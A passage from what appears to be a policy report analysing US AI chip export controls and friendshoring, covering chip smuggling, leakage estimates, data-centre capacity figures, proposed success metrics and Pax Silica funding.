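| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,160 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $33,000 |

Each unit of compute at Horinger costs about 2.4 times as much as at Colossus 2 and needs about 2.4 times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra cost is probably the bigger burden. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is 13% of Colossus 2's size in September 2026.

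Comparing two sites doesn't measure the effect of the controls on a whole country, and China's chipmakers were behind before 2022. Cottier and Bye nevertheless blame the controls for Huawei's lag. The strongest evidence for this is that the controls cover memory and manufacturing, Huawei's main constraints. Huawei still uses 5–7-nanometre processes, while TSMC has moved to 2-nanometre production. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but Epoch AI doesn't expect its first AI chip of that kind until 2030.

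The controls have also given China a reason to build its own chip industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese state support for chips since 2014, plus a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Much of this money came before the controls, so China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. SemiAnalysis says Chinese developers have also learned to get more from scarce chips, for example by processing many users' requests together.

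### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, equal to about eight sites the size of Horinger. If all were H100s, they would draw roughly 0.9 GW (range 0.4 to 2.1 GW). Smuggling has therefore given China a good deal of compute, though less than a company like Google can buy openly.

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to establish where chips have gone. Founded in 2023, it quickly became a large buyer. Its Malaysian subsidiary received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg analysis of customs records cited by Dubitsky (2026) in *Nvidia*, a newsletter highly critical of the chipmaker. If each GPU was at least as powerful as an H100, that is two-thirds more compute than Horinger has. But a delivery to Malaysia doesn't prove that the chips went on to China,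 and until November 2026 a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent them to Chinese customers without a licence.

The US Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the case with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

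On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The order covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will by default refuse any licence to supply them. The order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any occurred. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips.

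Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings by 1 December. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even if investigators prove diversion, the blacklisting came about two years after the inquiry began, which is half the time an owner typically keeps a generation of chips. Other cases have led to charges, and the Justice Department counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

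Chinese developers can also learn from American models without the chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three sources of American help: smuggled chips, rented chips and the answers of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own models. Neither chip controls nor friendshoring stops anyone from collecting a model's answers, so AI companies have to detect that themselves.

### Access as a reward

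Supporters of export controls argue that the controls make friendshoring more valuable, because access to American chips is a reward only if Washington can refuse it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China large numbers of H200s would let Chinese companies build data centres around the world to compete with American ones. Keeping those chips from China leaves other countries with fewer alternatives to the United States.

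In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed its plans to sell AI chips worldwide. A Gulf state that turns down American terms therefore has nowhere else to get a comparable amount of compute. Washington would have found it much harder to persuade G42 to remove its Huawei equipment if Huawei had been able to offer the company a large AI cluster.

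The argument applies less to Europe. Most German and Polish companies can already buy AI chips without a licence, so access is not a reward for them. Threatening to withdraw it would damage an alliance that the United States needs for other reasons. These countries have more to gain from investment, shared research and a say in the rules.

Access to chips is also a smaller reward for friendly countries than it was. Chinese companies have been able to apply for H200s since January, so permission to buy that chip is no longer much of a privilege, though permission to buy newer ones still is.

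### New sites as new leaks

BIS has long worried that friendshoring weakens export controls, because any data centre abroad could be a route for smuggling or remote use. It gave this reason for both the Diffusion Rule and the November rule. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data centres as a loophole that Chinese firms have used. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can't enforce its existing controls unless someone checks who the customers are.

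A simple calculation shows how much leakage a government could accept if it wanted to keep its lead over China. Suppose it supplies new chips to partner countries and a share *d* of them ends up in Chinese hands. The lead grows only if:

(1 − *d*) ÷ *d* > friendly compute ÷ Chinese compute

Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at 10%, so the ratio on the right is 7.2. The lead grows only if *d* is below 1 ÷ 8.2, or about 12%.

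Past leakage may have been higher than 12%. If smuggled chips were a third of China's 10% share of the world's compute, they made up 3.3% of the world total. Countries other than the United States and China had 18%. If all the smuggled chips passed through those countries, about 15% of the compute shipped there leaked, or 3.3 ÷ (18 + 3.3). This estimate is very rough, because the figures cover different periods and Epoch AI's range for smuggling is wide. It also averages careful operators with companies that may exist only to resell chips. A campus run by an American hyperscaler, with inspectors counting the racks, should lose far less than 12%.

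The calculation also assumes that chips placed abroad add to the total computing power of the United States and its allies. As long as chip factories run near capacity, most of the chips in a new foreign site would otherwise have gone to an American one. Moving them does not increase the combined lead, and any leak reduces it. Friendshoring data centres therefore helps most when American sites lack the power to run the chips.

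Friendly relations can also help with enforcement. American agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singapore's police, which they could hardly have done in a hostile country. The danger comes less from partner countries than from unvetted buyers, so rules on operators are better than limits on friendly countries.

### Building more instead of refusing sales

Few people argue that friendshoring could replace export controls altogether. Nvidia's Jensen Huang comes closest, having called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that the United States should want the whole world, including China, to build AI on American technology. Nvidia would gain from those sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also focus mostly on helping democracies build faster, and they accept that nobody can indefinitely keep authoritarian states from developing powerful AI. But they credit the controls with limiting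 China's access to the best chips and don't propose dropping them.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Under BIS's 50% limit, China could buy that many only if American customers had bought six million, but without controls there would be no such limit. To keep a lead of 7.2 to 1, the United States and its partners would have to add:

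7.2 × 3 million = 21.6 million H100-equivalents

That is about 20 sites like Colossus 2, at a total cost of roughly $700 billion. The sum is conceivable, since companies and governments are already spending almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. But it would come on top of what they already plan to spend, and TSMC would have to find the capacity to make the chips. At that price, building more data centres can't replace export controls.

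Friendshoring can replace export controls when the goal is something other than holding China back. A country that only wants a reliable supply of its own doesn't need to restrict anyone else's, and many host countries would prefer a policy that doesn't require them to take sides.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

Both policies assume that chips largely determine who leads in AI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, casts some doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time.

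China already has enough compute for that. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in:

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

Huawei's chips are harder to use for training than Nvidia's, and SemiAnalysis reports that using them delayed one of DeepSeek's models, so the real time would probably be longer. But even at half that speed, a site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could finish in ten weeks if its owner knew the same methods as Anthropic.

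backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller ones may soon be dangerous too. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's figure applies to most of the year's Claude models and not all of them, so the largest may have used more.

How much this weakens the case for controls depends on what they are for. A model's progress depends roughly on:

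effective compute = chips × efficiency of the algorithms

If better algorithms soon spread to both countries, both gain the same efficiency, and an American lead of seven to one in chips remains seven to one. Export controls can therefore still preserve a lead, but they can't keep China below a fixed level of ability for long, because each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed to reach it.

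Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It can also serve more customers and run more AI agents, regardless of how much it spent on training.

For friendshoring, the greater importance of algorithms mainly strengthens the case for keeping research at home. A spy who copies a new training method can use it on any chips, including Huawei's, and export controls will not prevent this.

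### Matching the policy to the aim

Export controls are better than friendshoring for slowing a rival, because friendshoring does not reduce China's supply. The controls on HBM and chipmaking machines deserve the most effort. A single chipmaking machine can add thousands of GPUs a year to China's total, far more than the one added by smuggling in a GPU. These controls require the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales, which their companies will find harder to accept if Washington keeps reopening the Chinese market for Nvidia.

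Controls of this kind give only a temporary lead. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, but Huawei's memory supply should improve by then. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. That benefit depends on governments and companies using the lead to be more careful.

Surviving a crisis over Taiwan requires friendshoring, specifically of chip factories, packaging plants and stocks of parts. Export controls don't help because they add no supply, and the lead they protect is exposed to the same crisis. Huawei makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia, but it relies mainly on factories in mainland China, while Nvidia relies on Taiwan. A blockade that stopped 96% of Nvidia's production would cut its output to Huawei's level. The overall American lead would shrink over several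 years, because chips already installed would keep running. Data centres in allied countries would help little, because they need the same chips.

Friendshoring and export controls work best together for influencing a host's rules on security, customers and surveillance. Friendshoring gives the host benefits it would not want to lose, and licensing lets the United States withhold some of them. The United States could combine the two by releasing chips in stages, as long as the host knows what each stage requires. Singapore's treatment in November gives other hosts little reason to expect a reward for cooperating.

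Host countries face the same choice. Because Huawei is short of chips, they can't win much by threatening to buy Chinese ones. Their bargaining position will improve if China's chip output grows or if American states block more data centres, so a host with spare electricity may do better by agreeing to a small first site now and negotiating the rest later.

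## Measuring whether the policy has worked

Governments and companies usually report progress on friendshoring by adding up pledges, which can go unfulfilled for years. Five other numbers would show more:

1. the AI computing capacity running in allied countries, in megawatts
2. the share of each chipmaking step that is outside the largest supplier
3. the time needed to replace a lost supplier or site
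4. the extra cost of buying from allies
5. the share of allied compute that restricted parties use

### How to obtain the numbers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how outside researchers can estimate running capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. A government can get a more accurate figure by asking operators for meter readings. Data centres normally use most of their capacity, so a 100 MW site that draws only 10 MW probably has idle or missing chips.

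Another measure is 100% minus the largest supplier's share of each chipmaking step. It is cruder than the concentration index but easier to explain. It should be calculated for both companies and countries, because the two results can move in opposite directions, as they did for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the year to mid-2026. Market research firms publish figures for memory and foundries, but a government would probably have to survey buyers to get them for packaging and substrates.

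Replacement time is the hardest to measure before a crisis. For data centres, recent construction times are a reasonable guide. For suppliers, a government can ask buyers how long they would need to approve another source, then test the answer with a small order. It should also subtract the time that stocks would last:

months without supply = months to replace − months of stock

If a packaging plant took 30 months to replace and stocks lasted four months, buyers would face a 26-month gap. Doubling the stocks would cut the gap to 22 months, but a second approved plant that could expand within a year would cut it to eight months.

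The cost premium is the difference in price between the same part from two places, plus what taxpayers contributed. If a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and $22,000 in Arizona, the buyer pays 10% more. If American grants and tax credits come to another $1,500 per wafer, the full premium is 17.5%.

Restricted use should be measured as a share of total chip hours, since a count of customers would give a small tenant the same weight as a huge one. Licence records will cover some of the largest Chinese users from February 2027, but they will miss anyone who uses a shell company to hide their identity. Auditors would need to pick rental hours at random and trace who was really using the chips. They should report licensed use separately, because use by a Chinese carmaker with a licence, for example, is not a failure of the policy.

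### What would have happened anyway

Even accurate numbers don't show what the policy achieved, because companies also build abroad to reach customers and find electricity. IFP points out that AI companies were already looking abroad in 2024 because of US power shortages. That September, the American-owned developer Scala proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil, eight months before President Trump announced the Gulf agreements. Microsoft's 2024 investment in the Emirati company G42 is weaker evidence that companies would invest abroad without the policy, because it came with assurances to the US and Emirati governments.

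The same problem applies to chip factories. TSMC announced its first advanced Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, so the whole project can't be credited to the Act. But TSMC expected public support from the start and might not have built the fab without it.

A common way to estimate a policy's effect is to compare a country that has an agreement with a similar one that doesn't:

effect = growth in the country with an agreement − growth in the other country

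If a country with a friendshoring agreement adds 500 MW of data-centre capacity in two years and a similar country without one adds 300 MW, the estimated effect of the agreement is 200 MW. But some projects may have moved from the second country to the first. If each country would have added 400 MW without the agreement, the policy moved 100 MW and added nothing to the total. The comparison also overstates the policy's effect if Washington chose a partner whose capacity would have grown faster anyway.

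The November 2026 chip rule offers a better test. In Singapore, local companies now need a licence for AI chips, while American ones can avoid that requirement. Both face the same shortage of land and power, so if their growth rates diverge, that would be good evidence of the rule's effect. The difference would still overstate the harm to Singapore if American companies took over the customers that local ones lost.

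Governments can also publish a forecast before a policy starts and compare it with the result. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. This forecast is a poor baseline for judging the Gulf agreements because it already includes the projects announced under them, but it would be more useful for judging later policies.

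US export officials could also ask each licence applicant where it would put the chips if it were refused a licence. Applicants would have a reason to name a rival country, so officials would need to check the answers against planning documents.

### What happened when supply chains moved away from China

Trade economists have studied a similar question since the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. In *Global Supply Chains*, Alfaro and Chor (2023) used United Nations trade records to track American imports by product. China's share of US goods imports fell from a peak of 21.6% in 2017 to 16.5% in 2022, part of what they call a "great reallocation". Vietnam's share rose by about two percentage points, and Mexico's also rose. Total imports reached a record in 2022, so Americans were buying from different countries rather than buying less.

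Vietnam and Mexico also tended to gain share in the individual products where China lost it, even after Alfaro and Chor allowed for earlier trends. Vietnam gained in telephones, clothing and textiles, and Mexico in car parts, glass and steel. Alfaro and Chor attribute most of the change to government policy, which the timing supports but doesn't prove.

In 2023, it was unclear whether the United States had come to depend less on China. Chinese trade with Vietnam and Mexico had increased, as had Chinese investment there, and a phone assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts counts as a Vietnamese import. Economists have tables that trace parts through several countries, but the newest ones available in 2023 ended in 2014 or 2018. Prices of imports from Vietnam and Mexico also tended to rise for the products in which China lost share, probably because production costs in those two countries were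 going up.

Some researchers use the term "connector countries" for places that link two blocs that trade less with each other directly. Economists at the International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that countries gaining a larger share of American imports had also received more Chinese exports and investment. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, describes Chinese components going to Mexico, Vietnam and India for assembly and then on to other markets. *Global Supply Chain Rerouting* (Hsu, Peng and Wu, 2024) develops a method for estimating, from records of individual customs transactions, how far a company still relies on China through suppliers that import Chinese inputs. It applies the method to listed American manufacturers that had bought from China before the trade war and also bought from Vietnam or Mexico.

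A simple sum shows how much these links matter:

total dependence = direct share + (connector's share × Chinese content of its goods)

China's direct share fell by 5.1 percentage points between 2017 and 2022. If all of that trade moved to countries whose goods were 30% Chinese by value, dependence on China would have fallen by only 3.6 points. At 60% Chinese content, it would have fallen by 2 points. The 30% and 60% figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the foreign parts in China's own exports.

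### How far this applies to chips and servers

The finding about indirect links applies to server assembly. A server built in Mexico counts as a Mexican import even if its processors came from Taiwan, so direct imports from Taiwan could fall without making a blockade any less dangerous. The four-digit product codes that Alfaro and Chor used are also too broad to track AI servers, because the code for computers includes laptops.

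Measuring Chinese content by value works badly for chips. Gallium and rare earths make up a tiny part of a server's price, so this measure would show almost no dependence on them, even though some components can't be made without them. A list of parts with no adequate source outside China would be more useful. The speed at which phone assembly shifted is also a poor guide for chips, because an advanced fab takes much longer to build and fill.

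Customs records also miss rented chips, and they don't show how much a country's own data centres depend on American suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the American think tank CNAS, finds that most national AI projects still rely heavily on foreign technology, most of it American.

### Announced and operating capacity in late 2026

Announced capacity still far exceeds operating capacity. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale projects in five countries (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Canada) that total about 21 GW. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of the 99 AI data centres it tracks at 15.7 GW, and most of the largest are in the United States. Its list is less complete outside the United States, so it probably omits some smaller allied sites.

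The table covers five projects. Where companies or governments gave only a number of chips, the power figure assumes about 2 kW per chip.

| Project | Announced | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW complete, December 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt campus, Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | Building work begun on the first 100 MW, September 2026 |
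| Humain campus, Saudi Arabia | 6 GW | Infrastructure contractor chosen, September 2026 |
| Stargate UK | About 60 MW | Paused, April 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | About 1 GW | No construction begun by June 2026; none open by late 2026 |

The Saudi entries come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (both 2026). Completed buildings account for about 1.5% of the capacity in the table, and it isn't clear that any chips are running in them. Nagraj reports that the Abu Dhabi developer was also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

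This comparison is a little unfair to new projects, since nobody expected 5 GW within two years. A better test is to divide running capacity by the capacity the developer promised by that date. According to The Straits Times, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi was due online in 2026, so the project will miss its target if the chips aren't running by the end of December. Missing it would not by itself make the project slow by normal standards, since Carnegie's estimate of 22 months for a project in the UAE, counted from the May 2025 announcement, runs to March 2027.

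OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was much faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running more than 200 MW of them by December. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its gigafactories.

The other four numbers also show limited progress:

| Measure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share outside the largest supplier country | About 10% for the most advanced chips, 18% for HBM, none for EUV lithography |
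| Time to replace | 22–42 months for a data centre, 5–10 years for advanced chip fabrication |
| Cost premium | Estimates from under 10% to 50% for chips made in Arizona |
| Use by restricted parties | No direct measurement; perhaps 15% of the compute shipped to countries other than the United States and China had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |

The leakage figure is the most worrying, because leakage above about 12% would shrink the American lead over China. It is also the least reliable, and it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent. Better data on restricted use would therefore help policymakers more than another count of announced data centre capacity.

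### Pax Silica's money

Pax Silica's spending is also hard to find. On 23 March 2026, Jacob Helberg, who leads the group for the State Department, said that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The consortium's investors, including Japan's SoftBank and the state-owned funds Temasek and Mubadala, would together manage as much as $1 trillion in assets, but they have not promised to spend that amount.

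Three days later, the State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. For the money to reach a project, Congress has to approve it, and the department has to sign an award and pay the recipient. Bureaucracy Times searched public records but could not determine how much of the fund had passed any of these stages by 17 November.

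The best-documented project is a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported in June that the United States was committing $50 million to it. The U.S. Department of State's call for applications, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), describes software that would verify where goods came from and who had handled them, then give trusted shippers faster customs clearance. The department offered one to three awards totalling about $50 million, "pending availability of funds", and planned to start on 30 September.

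Applicants had eight days between the announcement and the deadline, which probably limited competition. The government's grants listing, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), lists expected funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times says the figure needs an explanation but isn't proof that the money was missing. Seven weeks after the project's planned start, the publication had found no confirmed award, so publicly confirmed spending was still zero.

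The $50 million should not be added to the $250 million, because the call for applications says the project draws on the same fund. The call also lists CHIPS Act money for fiscal years 2023 and 2025, so Congress probably approved some of the funding before Pax Silica existed.

If the project goes ahead, the department will require a baseline assessment, quarterly updates and a final evaluation. Its examples of results include the numbers of shipments screened and flagged, but these would not show whether the system catches smugglers. Inspectors should also open a random sample of the shipments the system clears. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times notes that the strategy might not identify who receives the money.

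### Early signs of failure

Some problems should be visible well before the five numbers change:

- **Relabelled goods:** a partner's exports of servers or components rise along with its imports of the same goods from China, but its factories don't expand. Conflicting customs records, such as China's and Malaysia's figures for servers, are another sign.
- **Subsidy contests:** allies offer more public money for the same projects without increasing total capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise such a profitable industry and to speed up approvals instead. India's tax holiday until 2047 could push other hosts to match it.
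- **Idle sites:** buildings stand finished for months without power or chips. The Abu Dhabi campus deserves watching because of how much power it would need at full size. Orders for transformers and new power lines would show whether supply is keeping up.
- **Partners in rival groups:** more members of Pax Silica follow Kazakhstan into China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Membership alone is weak evidence, since a country may join a forum just to keep talking to both sides. A large order for Chinese AI chips, or a refusal to let inspectors check who uses American ones, would be a stronger sign.
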